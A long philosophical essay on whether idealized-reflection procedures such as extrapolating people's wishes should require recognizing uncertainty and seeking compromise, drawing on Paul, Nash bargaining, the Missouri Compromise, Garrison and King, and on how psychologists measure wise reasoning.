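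Nora can learn from Tom only what he can tell her, and he may not know how he will feel about the sale in ten years. She may not know how she will feel either. Recognizing uncertainty and change means noticing that something relevant to a decision is unknown or will change. This habit concerns the situation a person faces, unlike intellectual humility, which concerns their confidence in their own view.

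There are at least three kinds of uncertainty to recognize. Suppose a council must decide whether to move a riverside village. The councillors don't know whether the flood wall is sound, which is uncertainty about a fact. They don't know what the river will do over the next thirty years, or whether young families will stay, which is uncertainty about how events will unfold. They also don't know how much the older residents' attachment to their homes should count against the children's safety, which is uncertainty about what is right.

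Engineers can test the wall. More information about the river would help, but might not be enough. Johnson and colleagues list several reasons forecasts fail: small differences at the start can have large effects later, the process itself may be changing, or the situation may lie far outside anyone's experience. A wise person can prepare for such uncertainty without removing it. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost the election and asks what might have caused the loss. The council could likewise imagine the village empty in thirty years and ask how that happened.

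The council can't work out how to weigh attachment against safety from engineering or imagined futures. Johnson and colleagues treat a conflict between values with no common scale as an ambiguity in the goal, separate from any difficulty in assigning probabilities. A councillor who says "we can't be certain" might mean any of these kinds of uncertainty. He might be careful to acknowledge uncertainty about the wall without noticing that he has assumed an answer about the homes.

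Extrapolation would affect the three kinds of uncertainty differently. People who knew more would be unsure of fewer facts and make better forecasts, but like Carlsmith's galaxy Joe, they might still not know how to weigh their values.

### Foreseeing a change in one's own values

Some decisions change the person making them. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (L. A. Paul, 2019), a summary of Paul's 2014 book, begins with Dracula offering you the chance to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted tells you that you can't understand the value of being a vampire until you are one, but he is sure you will be very happy. An experience is epistemically transformative if you have to undergo it to learn something about what it is like. It is personally transformative if it changes what you care about most deeply. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" only for experiences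 that do both, and her main real-life example is having a first child.

The usual theory of rational choice is hard to apply to such experiences. A gambler with an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 can calculate that the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50 on average. The calculation needs a value for each outcome. According to Paul, someone deciding whether to become a parent based on what it would be like doesn't have a value for being a parent. They also don't know whose preferences should determine that value, because the parent they become may care about different things.

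The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies to Paul. Elizabeth Harman argues that a person who has looked after a much younger sibling knows something of what parenthood is like, though Paul answers that such a person may already have been transformed. Amy Kind holds that imagination comes in degrees, so someone could work up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly attributes failures of imagination to details that nobody thinks of, such as that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. These replies are persuasive about parenthood, but much less so about someone deaf from birth who wonders what hearing is like.

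Testimony can also help. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to predict how they would feel about a future event. They expected to do better by learning details of the event, but they did better by hearing how someone else had felt. This suggests that a future parent who asks other parents will learn more than Paul's argument might imply. But feeling happy with a new life is different from having new values, and there is less evidence about values. A project that the John Templeton Foundation describes will survey expecting parents before and after the birth to find out whether they feel they have learned something profound. That feeling alone wouldn't show whether they had foreseen how their priorities would change.

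Sarah Moss identifies a further limit on testimony. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who can't rule out belonging to the second group doesn't know that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding birth miraculous. The problem is much worse for a person facing an idealization. Nobody has ever known everything a superintelligence knows, or thought for a thousand years, so she has no one's experience to consult. She can recognize that her values may change, but she has little basis for saying how.

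*Cultivating wisdom through metacognition*, a preprint, recommends humility, perspective-taking and open-mindedness for transformative decisions, but cautions that they are not a cure-all. Perspective-taking seems the least promising of the three for the most extreme transformations, because a person would have to take the perspective of a future self she can't yet imagine or talk to.

### Predicting a change and endorsing it

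Derek Parfit described a young Russian aristocrat with socialist ideals who will one day inherit a fortune. The aristocrat foresees that wealth may change his mind, and tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist. He clearly recognizes uncertainty and change, but he rejects the change he foresees.

A good prediction does not give the later self any authority. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) observes that war leaves some people kinder and others more callous. A recruit who correctly gives himself a 40 per cent chance of becoming callous has no obvious reason to defer to what his callous later self would want. A person can also endorse a change without predicting it. In her book, Paul suggests that someone might choose parenthood to discover who they will become.

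Richard Pettigrew proposes that a decision should combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, weighted by how likely each possible future self is. In an invented example that leaves out past selves, the recruit gives equal weight to his present and future values and scores each life from 0 to 10. He now scores army life 4, but would score it 8 if it made him kinder and 7 if it made him callous. He now scores staying at home 6, and his future self would score it 5.

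- Enlisting scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7) = 5.8.
- Staying at home scores 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5.

The calculation favours the army partly because the callous man would be content with his life. If the recruit instead scores that outcome by his present standards, at 1, enlisting falls to 4.6 and he should stay at home. Both calculations use the same prediction, but they differ in whether he accepts the callous man's values as a measure of how well things turned out.

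Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, and that the satisfactions of different selves are hard to put on one scale. Both objections would also apply to an extrapolation that combined several possible future versions of Fred.

### Spread without recognition

Yudkowsky's term "spread" already covers some of this uncertainty. It refers to the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish, which can be high even when the person feels no doubt. Suppose a devout man is certain that he will never leave his church, while the best forecast gives him a 40 per cent chance of leaving after ten more years of study. The procedure records spread on every wish that depends on his faith, although he recognizes no uncertainty. Conversely, a woman may agonize over whether to forgive her sister when anyone who knows her well could predict that she will.

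Spread therefore can't show that a person has reflected wisely, and wise reflection need not reduce it. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating a person's wish to be better could either increase or reduce spread. Someone who is undecided about what kind of person to become may be unpredictable on a million other questions. But someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were nicer.

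Even if the procedure keeps options open wherever spread is high, as CEV is meant to, the devout man's own recognition of uncertainty could matter, because it could change what he wants and not just how much the machine relies on his wish. While he is certain, he might want the machine to bind his grandchildren to the church. Once he recognizes that he may change, and that they may differ from him, he might want to leave them free to choose. Recognition need not change his wish, though, since Parfit's Russian might respond to it by trying to bind his future self more tightly.

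### Applying the five tests

The condition that people consider other perspectives is indeterminate until someone specifies whose perspectives count, how many a person must consider and when to stop. Including everyone affected by a decision makes the condition partly circular, because whether animals and future people count is itself a moral question. Considering other perspectives can change the outcome by giving people information about others or by making them attend to what they already know. Asking people what they think has an independent justification, because it makes the asker more accurate. Imagining their views without asking lacks that justification. It may increase empathy and cooperation, but a designer who required it for those reasons would be choosing it partly for the conclusions it favours. Asking is also easier to check, as long as the other person is alive to confirm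 the answer.

Recognizing uncertainty and change is better justified, since treating an open question as settled, or a changing situation as fixed, is a mistake whatever a person values. It can change the outcome of reflection, most clearly by making people prefer choices they can undo. On matters of fact, the condition is fairly determinate and non-circular, and other people can check it by comparing forecasts with what happens. On moral questions it is indeterminate and circular, because someone has to decide which questions are open, and a defender of slavery and an abolitionist would disagree about which ones are. The condition is hardest to check when people predict how idealization would change their values, because nobody has been idealized.

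## Seeking compromise and the risk to moral progress

An abolitionist would score higher on some measures of wise reasoning for seeking a compromise with a defender of slavery, although the Common Wisdom Model requires only balance. If a designer built that scoring into an extrapolation procedure, people might count as having reflected well because they had agreed to leave a wrong in place.

### Compromise, consensus and balance

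In *Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson urge compromise in U.S. politics* (2012), the two political theorists define a classic compromise as an agreement in which every side sacrifices something to get what it sees as an improvement on the status quo. What each side gives up depends partly on the will of the others. Their example is the American Tax Reform Act of 1986, which as a whole satisfied neither party's principles. Democrats closed loopholes that favoured the wealthy, but had to accept a cut in the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 per cent. Republicans got the lower rate, but had to accept losing about $30 billion a year in tax deductions.

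Consensus requires no such sacrifice, because the parties share the values behind the decision. Gutmann and Thompson think politicians exaggerate how often they can reach consensus. In 1986, almost everyone agreed that the tax system should be fairer, but the agreement broke down once legislators had to negotiate specific terms.

People can sometimes all get what they want even if they share no values. Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, called this integration. She was once in a room in the Harvard library with someone who wanted the window open when she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. He got more air and she avoided the north wind, so neither had to give anything up.

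Compromise, consensus and integration all involve at least two parties, but one person can balance interests alone. Nora might weigh her need for money against Tom's fear of losing his neighbours and conclude that they should sell all of the farm or none of it. If they sell half because neither will give way entirely, they have compromised, perhaps without weighing their interests at all.

### The objection

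The charge that compromise obstructs moral progress has five steps:

1. The terms of a compromise depend on what the parties claim and on how well each would do without an agreement.
2. Past wrongs often influence both.
3. Some claims deserve no weight.
4. A person who seeks a compromise gives some weight to every claim that a party presses.
5. So an ideal of reflection that rewards seeking compromise will preserve some wrongs.

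Follett's account of a wage dispute in Massachusetts supports the first premise. The lowest-paid girls in the industry earned about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Follett thought this was far more than anyone could seriously expect to get at once. Negotiators who expect a compromise ask for extra because they know they will have to give up part of what they ask for, so the employers never learned what the girls really thought they should have. Splitting the difference would therefore reward whichever side had exaggerated more.

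Need matters too. Margalit (2006) shows this in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* with the biblical story of Abraham, who wants to buy a burial place from Ephron. Margalit supposes that the site is worth 450 silver shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron. Any price in between benefits both, and the halfway price is 325. But Abraham has to bury his wife quickly while Ephron can wait, and the price in the Bible is 400.

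The fourth premise is less secure, since a person might offer a concession to a kidnapper without thinking his demand has any merit. Margalit's account gives the premise some support. He holds that the clearest cases of compromise are free of coercion and express recognition of the other side's point of view, which gives that view some legitimacy. Paying a kidnapper is therefore a poor example of compromise. A freely negotiated settlement with slaveholders would be a better one, and it would treat their claim as one a reasonable person might make.

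### Dividing a hundred units

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to calculate the outcome when two rational people have to agree on how to divide something. Each has a fallback, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains beyond their fallbacks.

Suppose Ivo and Jane are dividing 100 units, and each values every unit equally. If Ivo gets *x*, Jane gets 100 − *x*.

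- If both fallbacks are 0, the product is *x* × (100 − *x*). It is largest when *x* is 50, so they get 50 each.
- If Ivo's fallback is 60 and Jane's is 0, the product is (*x* − 60) × (100 − *x*). It is largest when *x* is 80, so Ivo gets 80 and Jane gets 20.

In the second case, each gains 20 units over their fallback, so they share equally in the benefit of agreeing. If Ivo had earned his 60 units, Jane might accept this as fair. But if he had seized control of them before the talks began, he would still end up with 30 more units than he would have got from equal fallbacks, and so would keep half the advantage he gained by force.

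The parties could refuse to count what Ivo seized and bargain as if both fallbacks were 0. Someone would then have to decide that he had no right to the 60 units, and that moral judgment can't come from the compromise itself. A condition that required people to compromise would be determinate once its designers had fixed the fallbacks, but they couldn't fix them fairly without first answering part of the moral question. The condition would therefore fail the test of non-circularity.

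People who take no part in the bargaining are worse off still, because the calculation doesn't include their gains and losses. For example, if 40 of the 100 units belong to a third person, Kit, who isn't bargaining, the calculation leaves out whatever Kit gains or loses.

| Who bargains | Ivo gets | Jane gets | Kit gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo and Jane only, both with a fallback of 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
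| All three, and Kit keeps her 40 units if the talks fail | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| All three, and everyone gets nothing if the talks fail | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

If Kit is left out, Ivo and Jane can divide her property, and each could truthfully report that both sides were reasonable. Including her helps, but it protects her fully only if she can keep what is hers without the others' agreement. In the last case, she takes part as an equal and still ends up with less than she owned.

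Integration can also harm people who are absent. Follett's solution worked because the next room was empty. If someone had been reading there, two people could have got everything they wanted by making a third person cold. Gutmann and Thompson describe a similar problem in legislatures, where politicians sometimes satisfy every side by spending more, which leaves more debt to younger or future generations.

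### The Missouri Compromise and Garrison

In 1820, the United States Congress had to decide whether to admit Missouri as a slave state, which would have upset the balance between slave and free states. It admitted Missouri with slavery and Maine without it, and prohibited slavery in the rest of the Louisiana Territory north of latitude 36°30'. Both sides accepted limits on where their own systems could spread.

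Enslaved people had the most at stake in the Missouri Compromise but no part in making it. The act, reproduced in the National Archives' *Missouri Compromise (1820)*, gives the vote for Missouri's constitutional convention to free white male citizens aged 21 or over, and to anyone else already qualified to vote for the territorial assembly. It sets no date for freeing the people enslaved in Missouri. It forbids slavery north of the line "forever" but lets slaveholders reclaim anyone who escapes there, so people fleeing slavery in Missouri had no safe refuge within the territory.

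The Missouri Compromise did not settle the dispute between the states for long either. Congress repealed the ban in 1854, and three years later the Supreme Court held that it had been unconstitutional. Follett would have expected the conflict to return, because she thought people who give up part of what they want in a compromise will later try to get all of it. This case fits her prediction, though one example can't show that compromises usually end this way.

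The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison rejected all such agreements. He told a New York audience in February 1854, in *No Compromise with Slavery*, that his abolitionism "admits of no compromise" and that any compact made at the slave's expense was null and void. He took other perspectives into account. He listed twelve arguments for slavery, including that emancipation would ruin the owners and that freeing everyone at once would be dangerous. He said he reached his verdict by supposing that he was the slave, that his wife was for sale and that his children would go to the highest bidder, and he denied that he had forgotten the master's welfare.

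Garrison's speech would probably earn a mixed score for wise reasoning. He considered several perspectives, including one that most white Americans of his day avoided, but he called the twelve arguments "the logic of Bedlam" and offered nothing to the people who made them. A scorer who rewarded compromise would mark him down for the part of his reasoning that most people now think he got right. The case shows that a person can consider many perspectives and correctly conclude that one side's claim deserves nothing. It doesn't show that uncompromising people are usually right, because defenders of slavery could be just as uncompromising.

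Garrison at least lived in a society where some people supported abolition. Margalit calls such a position a live option, and thinks it fair to blame Thomas Jefferson for accepting slavery but anachronistic to blame King Hammurabi, who ruled Mesopotamia about 4,000 years ago. A search for compromise under Hammurabi might have produced milder rules for slaves, but it could hardly have produced abolition if nobody was asking for it. Yudkowsky wanted his extrapolation procedure to find practices that people now regard as normal but would later recognize as crimes, as happened with slavery. If nobody yet objects to such a practice, a compromise among present claims will not change it.

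### Douglass on Lincoln

Frederick Douglass gave a more favourable account of political caution in *The Freedmen’s Monument to Abraham Lincoln*, his speech at the monument's unveiling in 1876. Lincoln had put saving the Union before ending slavery. Douglass argued that the opposite order would have driven away a powerful class of Americans and made it impossible to resist the rebellion, so Lincoln would have achieved neither aim. He said that Lincoln seemed "tardy, cold, dull, and indifferent" by the standards of abolition, but swift and radical by the standards of the country whose opinion he had to consult.

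Douglass's defence supports compromise about the order and pace of reform, but not about whether slavery was wrong, on which Douglass never gave way. His claim about what would have happened if the President had put abolition first also can't be tested. But if he was right, a President who had reasoned exactly like Garrison and acted on that reasoning immediately would have left more people in slavery.

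### King and the white moderate

In *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King (1963) wrote that he had almost concluded that the white moderate was a greater obstacle to Black freedom than the Ku Klux Klan. In King's view, the moderate cared more about order than justice, and preferred a "negative peace" without tension to a "positive peace" with justice. Such a person might do well on a measure that rewarded compromise, since he would always be looking for terms that calmed both sides.

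King wanted negotiation. In his *Letter From the Birmingham Jail*, he recounts that he and his colleagues repeatedly postponed their demonstrations while they waited for the defeat of Eugene "Bull" Connor, the city's segregationist commissioner of public safety. When critics asked why they didn't negotiate instead of marching, King replied that negotiation was the purpose of the marches. Nonviolent direct action, he argued, would create enough tension to force the issue on a community that had constantly refused to negotiate.

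In the bargaining example's terms, the demonstrations changed the fallback. If Ivo gets 60 units when talks fail and Jane gets nothing, they settle on 80 and 20. If a boycott cuts his fallback to 20, the same calculation gives 60 and 40. The second settlement is closer to equal, although neither has become more willing to compromise. King's letter therefore supports a more limited objection. Seeking compromise can be reasonable once the weaker side has enough power to bargain, but a person who urges compromise before then is asking the weaker side to accept terms that reflect its weakness.

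### Rotten compromises

Margalit tries to separate the compromises that people may make from those they should refuse. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains a political order in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent. By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. He notes that the victims are usually not a party to the agreement. Cruelty and humiliation matter more to him than other wrongs because he thinks they attack the idea of shared humanity on which morality depends.

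Margalit applies the definition to the American constitution, which let the slave trade continue until 1808 and required states to hand over people who had escaped. The constitution did not create slavery, and he thinks the Union probably did more to undermine it than to maintain it. But he judges the framers by what they could have believed in good faith at the time. They would have needed to expect the Union to end slavery within about a generation, not just eventually, because nobody may sacrifice one generation's lives to improve the lives of the next. James Madison disliked the twenty-year delay but defended it because imports could have continued forever under the previous arrangement. Margalit says the delay was at the limit of what his test allows, and the clause concerned only the import of slaves.

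The Missouri Compromise does worse on this test. It contained no plan to end slavery where it already existed, within a generation or later. Its defenders would have to rely on Margalit's one exception, which permits a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. They could argue that without the Missouri Compromise, the Union would have broken up and slavery would have lasted longer. Like Douglass's argument about Lincoln, this depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

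The exception is also hard to reconcile with Margalit's description of a rotten compromise as one to avoid "come what may", though he admits in the lecture that the phrase is an overstatement. According to a review in Commonweal, his later book states the prohibition strongly but treats a compromise with Stalin's regime as more acceptable than one with Hitler's. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) draws a similar boundary in different terms, between dirty compromises, which people ought to make even though they involve them in wrongdoing, and rotten compromises, which some philosophers say people should never make.

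A designer could exclude many of the worst results by adding Margalit's prohibition to a rule that rewarded compromise. But the prohibition works best for people who already accept the moral conclusion it protects, because they need to know who counts as fully human and what counts as treating them otherwise. A slaveholder who denied that slavery humiliated anyone would not consider the Missouri Compromise rotten.

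### Compromise as a condition of reform

The objection depends on the assumption that people who refuse to compromise will get something better. In *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, Gutmann and Thompson (2013) argue that in a democracy, refusing to compromise often leaves the status quo in place, including whatever harm results from doing nothing. They accept that many compromises reinforce the existing balance of power, but say that compromise is also the main, and often the only, way for democratic politics to improve on present conditions. For any proposal, they would ask whether it, or a feasible alternative, is better than what will happen without it.

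They refuse to set the limits of compromise in advance. They think a rule allowing compromise on interests but never on principles would exclude too many good agreements, because people can usually realize a principle in part. Someone who believes in universal health care can support a law that covers half of those who lack it. This is plausible for health care but less so for slavery. Garrison would have said that a law freeing half the slaves was still a crime against the rest, though those it would have freed might not have accepted that as a reason to oppose it.

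Gutmann and Thompson also give uncompromising people a place in politics. Candidates need firm positions so that voters can tell them apart, and social movements need firm demands to attract support. Legislators then have to make concessions to pass laws. On this view, a society needs both Garrison and Lincoln, so an ideal that required everyone to seek compromise would remove part of what makes good compromises possible. Baume and Papadopoulos (2022) weighed the objections to compromise in democracies against the replies and found that most, but not all, of the objections could be qualified or answered.

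This defence depends on the fact that legislators need one another's votes, and a person reflecting on what is right has no such need. If Nora thinks carefully about the farm and concludes that Tom's claim is much stronger than hers, she has no deadlock to break by moving back towards the middle. The argument that reform requires compromise is strong in politics, but it gives no reason to make compromise a condition on an individual's reflection.

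### Compromise over action but not belief

An abolitionist legislator might vote for a law that frees only children born after a certain date, because it is the best law that can pass, while still believing that their parents' enslavement is wrong. Gutmann and Thompson similarly say that classic compromises leave the conflict of values unresolved. So a defender of compromise can say that it applies to what people do together and doesn't require them to change their beliefs.

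That reply answers much of the objection, but it also makes the search for compromise unsuitable as an idealization condition. Extrapolating the legislator's wishes is meant to find out what she would want, and combining them with other people's wishes is a separate step. If the condition has already led her to want a compromise, the procedure may discount her view twice. Suppose permanent slavery is 0 on a scale and immediate abolition is 100. If she wants 100 and a slaveholder wants 0, averaging their wishes gives 50. If she has already moved to 50 for the sake of compromise and he hasn't moved, the average is 25.

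Requiring both to seek compromise wouldn't fully solve the problem. If each moved halfway to the middle, to 75 and 25, the average would still be 50, but the procedure would have lost the information that one of them thought slavery wholly wrong. If her reasons later turned out to be much better than his, the machine would have only the softened wishes to work with.

Some people want to compromise. When a couple chooses where to spend a holiday, each may care more about the other enjoying it than about getting their own first choice. An extrapolation should respect that wish where people have it, but it doesn't follow that the designers should give it to people who lack it.

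### A rule that is hard to remove

Yudkowsky had second thoughts about his own first set of rules because of a related danger, that people might never agree strongly enough to make large improvements on the programmers' first design. He thought a good enough outcome might require rewriting the initial procedure entirely instead of settling for something like a political compromise.

Yudkowsky would have liked to live in a world that required compromise on rules but not on meta-rules, the rules for making and changing other rules. Compromise is itself a meta-rule, and he considered it "almost impossible to get rid of" if people have to compromise about how to do so. Suppose one camp wants to abolish a requirement to compromise and another wants to keep it. If they meet halfway, half of the requirement remains. If they meet halfway again, a quarter remains, and they never remove it completely.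 He concluded that an initial procedure shouldn't begin with steps that people can't easily reverse.

His remark concerns how a procedure combines many people's wishes, but an idealization condition could have the same effect. If the designers made everyone seek compromise when reflecting, then people who later had to decide whether to keep that condition would tend to look for a middle course between keeping and dropping it. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the condition was good.

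Removing compromise from the meta-rules also has a drawback. A large majority that can rewrite everything at once can also remove a minority's protections, and Follett called one side's victory over the other "domination". A designer may reasonably want to make such victories difficult, but vetoes or protected rights can do this openly in the rules for combining wishes, without changing how each person reasons.

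### What survives

The surviving component is a requirement to balance interests. Before reaching a conclusion, a person should identify everyone the decision affects, including those with no power to bargain, and consider what each has at stake. The person should look for a solution that satisfies everyone, as Follett did in the library, and check that it does not harm anyone else. If there is no such solution, the person should weigh the interests on their merits and may decide wholly in favour of one side. Adapting a wise-reasoning score for this purpose would require removing the points for seeking compromise.

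The requirement to consider what everyone has at stake is justified regardless of its results, because a person who overlooks someone's stake has missed a relevant fact about the decision. It can also change the outcome. In 1820, anyone who took it seriously would have considered the enslaved people of Missouri. Other people can check whether a reasoner has considered a particular group more easily than whether the reasoner has given that group's interests the right weight, because they may disagree about what the right weight is. Garrison could meet the requirement and conclude that the slaveholder's claim to own people deserved no weight. A slaveholder could also meet it by listing everything his slaves stood to lose, and then decide that it mattered very little.

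## How wise reasoning is measured

Judging how well a slaveholder reasoned about what his slaves stood to lose is harder than checking whether he listed it all. Psychologists measure wise reasoning in two main ways. They ask people to talk or write about a dilemma and have trained raters score the answers, or they ask people to recall a real conflict and rate their own reasoning in it. A designer who made wise reasoning a condition on reflection would need a method like these to tell whether anyone had met it.

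### Raters and dilemmas

The open-ended method developed from Baltes's think-aloud interviews. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* summarizes the version for wise reasoning, in which participants read about a personal problem or a large social one, then say or write how it might unfold and why. They get no instruction to consider anyone's perspective or admit doubt, so they do either only on their own initiative. Raters look for intellectual humility, seeing others' perspectives, integrating different perspectives, and recognizing uncertainty and change.

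Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising*, used a similar method with 51 graduate students in China:

1. Each participant read a short dilemma. In one, a successful student suddenly finds university meaningless and wants to drop out. In the other, a friendless student wants to kill himself after a classmate rejects him.
2. The participant thought about the dilemma for six minutes with closed eyes.
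3. The participant gave three minutes of advice to a camera. The experimenter left the room so that people would speak more freely.
4. Two trained undergraduates read transcripts of the advice and rated it on three criteria.
5. The researchers added the two raters' marks for each criterion, then added the criteria to get a total.

Huang's raters scored metacognitive humility (recognizing uncertainty and the limits of one's knowledge), metacognitive flexibility (considering many circumstances and varying the advice to suit them) and perspective taking. These categories don't quite match the four above. If a participant said that nobody could know how the student would feel in a year, Huang's raters would count that as humility, while raters using the other scheme could count it under uncertainty and change. So a designer who asked for "humility" would also have to specify a scoring guide.

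Raters usually train by scoring practice answers and discussing where they differ. Huang and colleagues measured agreement between their raters with Cronbach's alpha, which was above 0.82 for every criterion. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and is high when raters put the answers in much the same order, even if they give different marks. If one rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, alpha is exactly 1, although the raters never gave the same answer the same mark. With a pass mark of 3, the first rater would pass one answer and the second would pass two. An alpha of 0.82 is therefore good evidence that raters can rank answers consistently, but it doesn't show whether they would agree about who had passed.

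Another problem is that adding the criteria together lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. People who scored well on one criterion did tend to score well on the others (alpha was above 0.71), but a participant who showed great humility and ignored everyone else's point of view could still tie with one who did moderately well on both. That may be acceptable in a study of what makes people wise, but a designer who thinks both habits are necessary would have to set a separate minimum for each.

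Longer answers can also score higher because they give the speaker more chances to mention another perspective. Huang's three-minute limit reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, since people speak at different speeds.

### Rating one's own reasoning

People rate their own reasoning on the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), so it doesn't need outside raters. Participants in *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* recalled a recent conflict with a friend or colleague. To help them remember it accurately, the researchers asked what they had been doing when it happened and who was involved. Participants then rated 21 statements about their reasoning from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The statements fall into five groups.

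| Group | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | "Tried to communicate with the other person what we might have in common" |
| Change and multiple outcomes | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" |
| Intellectual humility | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" |
| Search for compromise | "Considered first whether a compromise was possible in resolving the situation" |
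| Outsider's viewpoint | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" |

Some statements fit their group better than others. For example, a person could tell an opponent what they have in common without finding out how the opponent sees the quarrel. People get credit on the compromise statement for considering compromise first, which is the presumption a designer has reason to avoid. Compromise has its own group, so the designer could drop those statements, but researchers would then have to retest the shortened scale.

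*Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scale originally had an alpha above 0.90, meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. In later samples, alpha was 0.90 in the study of northern and southern China, and 0.88 for Chinese and 0.93 for American participants in Cheng's research.

The scale is this consistent partly because it is long. With 21 statements, alpha reaches 0.90 when the average correlation between statements is only about 0.30. Four statements with the same average correlation would have an alpha of about 0.63. Statements within a group probably correlate more strongly than that, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, a score for humility alone is likely to be less reliable than the total score.

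Cheng and colleagues report that the original researchers also tested whether the statements cluster as intended, using two standard measures of fit. The comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.983, and the root mean square error of approximation, which is 0 for a perfect model, was 0.036. Both values are good by the usual conventions. But good fit only shows which statements go together, not that they measure wise reasoning.

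People's scores on the SWIS correlated at 0.48 with their scores two years later. If scores follow a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 people who score above average the first time will do so again, compared with 50 if the two scores were unrelated. The correlation may not be higher because some people became wiser or less wise, or because some recalled a different kind of conflict the second time, since one person's score can vary considerably from event to event. Careless answers could also lower the correlation. Cheng and colleagues excluded 61 of their 300 American participants and 20 of their 250 Chinese participants for failing at least one of three attention checks.

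Researchers also use the scale to ask different questions. Participants usually report whether they used each strategy, but Cheng and colleagues had them think of an ongoing conflict, imagine the relationship getting worse, and rate how useful each strategy would be. A man could truthfully rate an outsider's viewpoint as very useful without ever having tried to adopt one. His score would show that he recognizes good advice about reasoning, but not that he follows it. Alpha is high in both versions and can't distinguish between them, because people can be as consistent about what they approve of as about what they did.

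### One answer, scored twice

Suppose a researcher asks Nora to write about her dispute with Tom over the farm. She writes:

"Tom wants to keep the farm because he is afraid of losing his neighbours. I could be wrong, as we have hardly spoken since the funeral. He might feel differently in a year. I still think we should sell now. I need the money, and he will get used to it."

Two raters mark the answer from 0 (absent) to 2 (developed) on each of the five SWIS groups. Nora then fills in the SWIS about the same dispute, and the researcher averages her ratings within each group. All the numbers are invented.

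| Component | Rater A (0 to 2) | Rater B (0 to 2) | Nora (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Change and multiple outcomes | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Intellectual humility | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Search for compromise | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Outsider's viewpoint | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Overall | 4 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | 4.1 on average |

The raters disagree about humility. Rater A sees a single clause of doubt, while Rater B gives full marks because Nora explained why she might be wrong. Nora rates herself close to the top of her scale and the raters' totals are at or just below the middle of theirs, but this comparison means little because the scales have different units. The differences between components are more informative. Nora says she looked hard for a compromise and tried to see the dispute as an outsider would, but the raters found no sign of either.

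Nora may be right. Perhaps she spent three evenings working out whether they could sell half the land, and didn't mention it because the researcher hadn't asked. Or she may be remembering herself as fairer than she was, or have first thought about an outsider's view when she read the statement. Raters can't give credit for reasoning that a person leaves out, and someone who claims reasoning that never took place still scores higher on the questionnaire. A follow-up question would help with both problems. If Nora says she considered a compromise, the researcher could ask her to describe its terms.

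Neither method involves asking Tom whether Nora is right about him. The raters gave her full marks for perspective because she attributed a specific fear to him, and they would have given her the same marks if he had no such fear.

### General questionnaires

In older questionnaires, people describe what they are like in general. The Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 statements about a person's cognitive, reflective and compassionate qualities. Agreeing with "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone" raises the score, and agreeing with "Ignorance is bliss" lowers it. The Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory has 35 statements, including "I can learn a lot from others" and "My peace of mind is not easily upset".

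These statements are quick to answer, but respondents can easily see which answers sound wise. People who want to think well of themselves can choose these answers without intending to deceive anyone. The problem is worse for humility than for most traits. A woman who notices how often she refuses to listen may give herself a low rating and so score below a man who never notices and rates himself highly, even though she is humbler than he is.

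The SWIS reduces this bias by tying each statement to one event that the person has just reconstructed in detail. Claiming to have double-checked an opinion last Tuesday is harder than claiming to be open-minded. But people still have to report on themselves, and they may remember their behavior too favorably. The open-ended method avoids self-description, and according to Huang and colleagues, earlier studies found that the version with the camera minimized people's wish to look good.

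Researchers can also adjust for the bias statistically. In *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete*, Grossmann, Peetz and colleagues (2024) found that wise reasoning is associated both with thinking about a situation in general terms and with thinking about it in concrete detail, even when they controlled for possible response bias. In pilot studies they also controlled for how much people had written, as a rough measure of effort. Such controls can show that a relationship across many people isn't merely due to self-flattery, but they are much less useful for deciding whether Nora has flattered herself.

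### Why the measures disagree

People who do well on one of these measures do well on the others only slightly more often than chance, which suggests that the methods don't all measure the same thing well. The original study of the SWIS found correlations of 0.19 to 0.39 with other measures, and wisdom researchers usually find correlations no higher than about 0.30. At a correlation of 0.30, about 60 of every 100 people who are above average on one measure are also above average on the other.

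The choice of measure can determine what a study finds. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* reports that studies comparing people of different ages have found that wisdom rises with age, falls, doesn't change, peaks in middle age, or is lowest in middle age. A designer asking whether people who "had grown up farther" would be wiser could find support for any answer by choosing a measure that gives it.

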